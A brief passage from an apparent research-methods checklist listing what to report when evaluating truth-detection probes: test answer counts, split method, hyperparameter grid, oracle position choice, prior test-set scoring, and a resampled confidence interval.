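- the number of true and false test answers, and how many different questions they come from;
- whether the split was by question or by answer;
- the full grid, including regularization strengths and ways of handling tokens;
- whether the oracle used one position for all datasets or a separate one for each;
- how many configurations the researchers had already scored on the same test set, as Rathmayr and colleagues did;
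- a confidence interval for the difference between the two validation-selected methods, which the researcher can get by resampling questions and scoring both methods on each resample.
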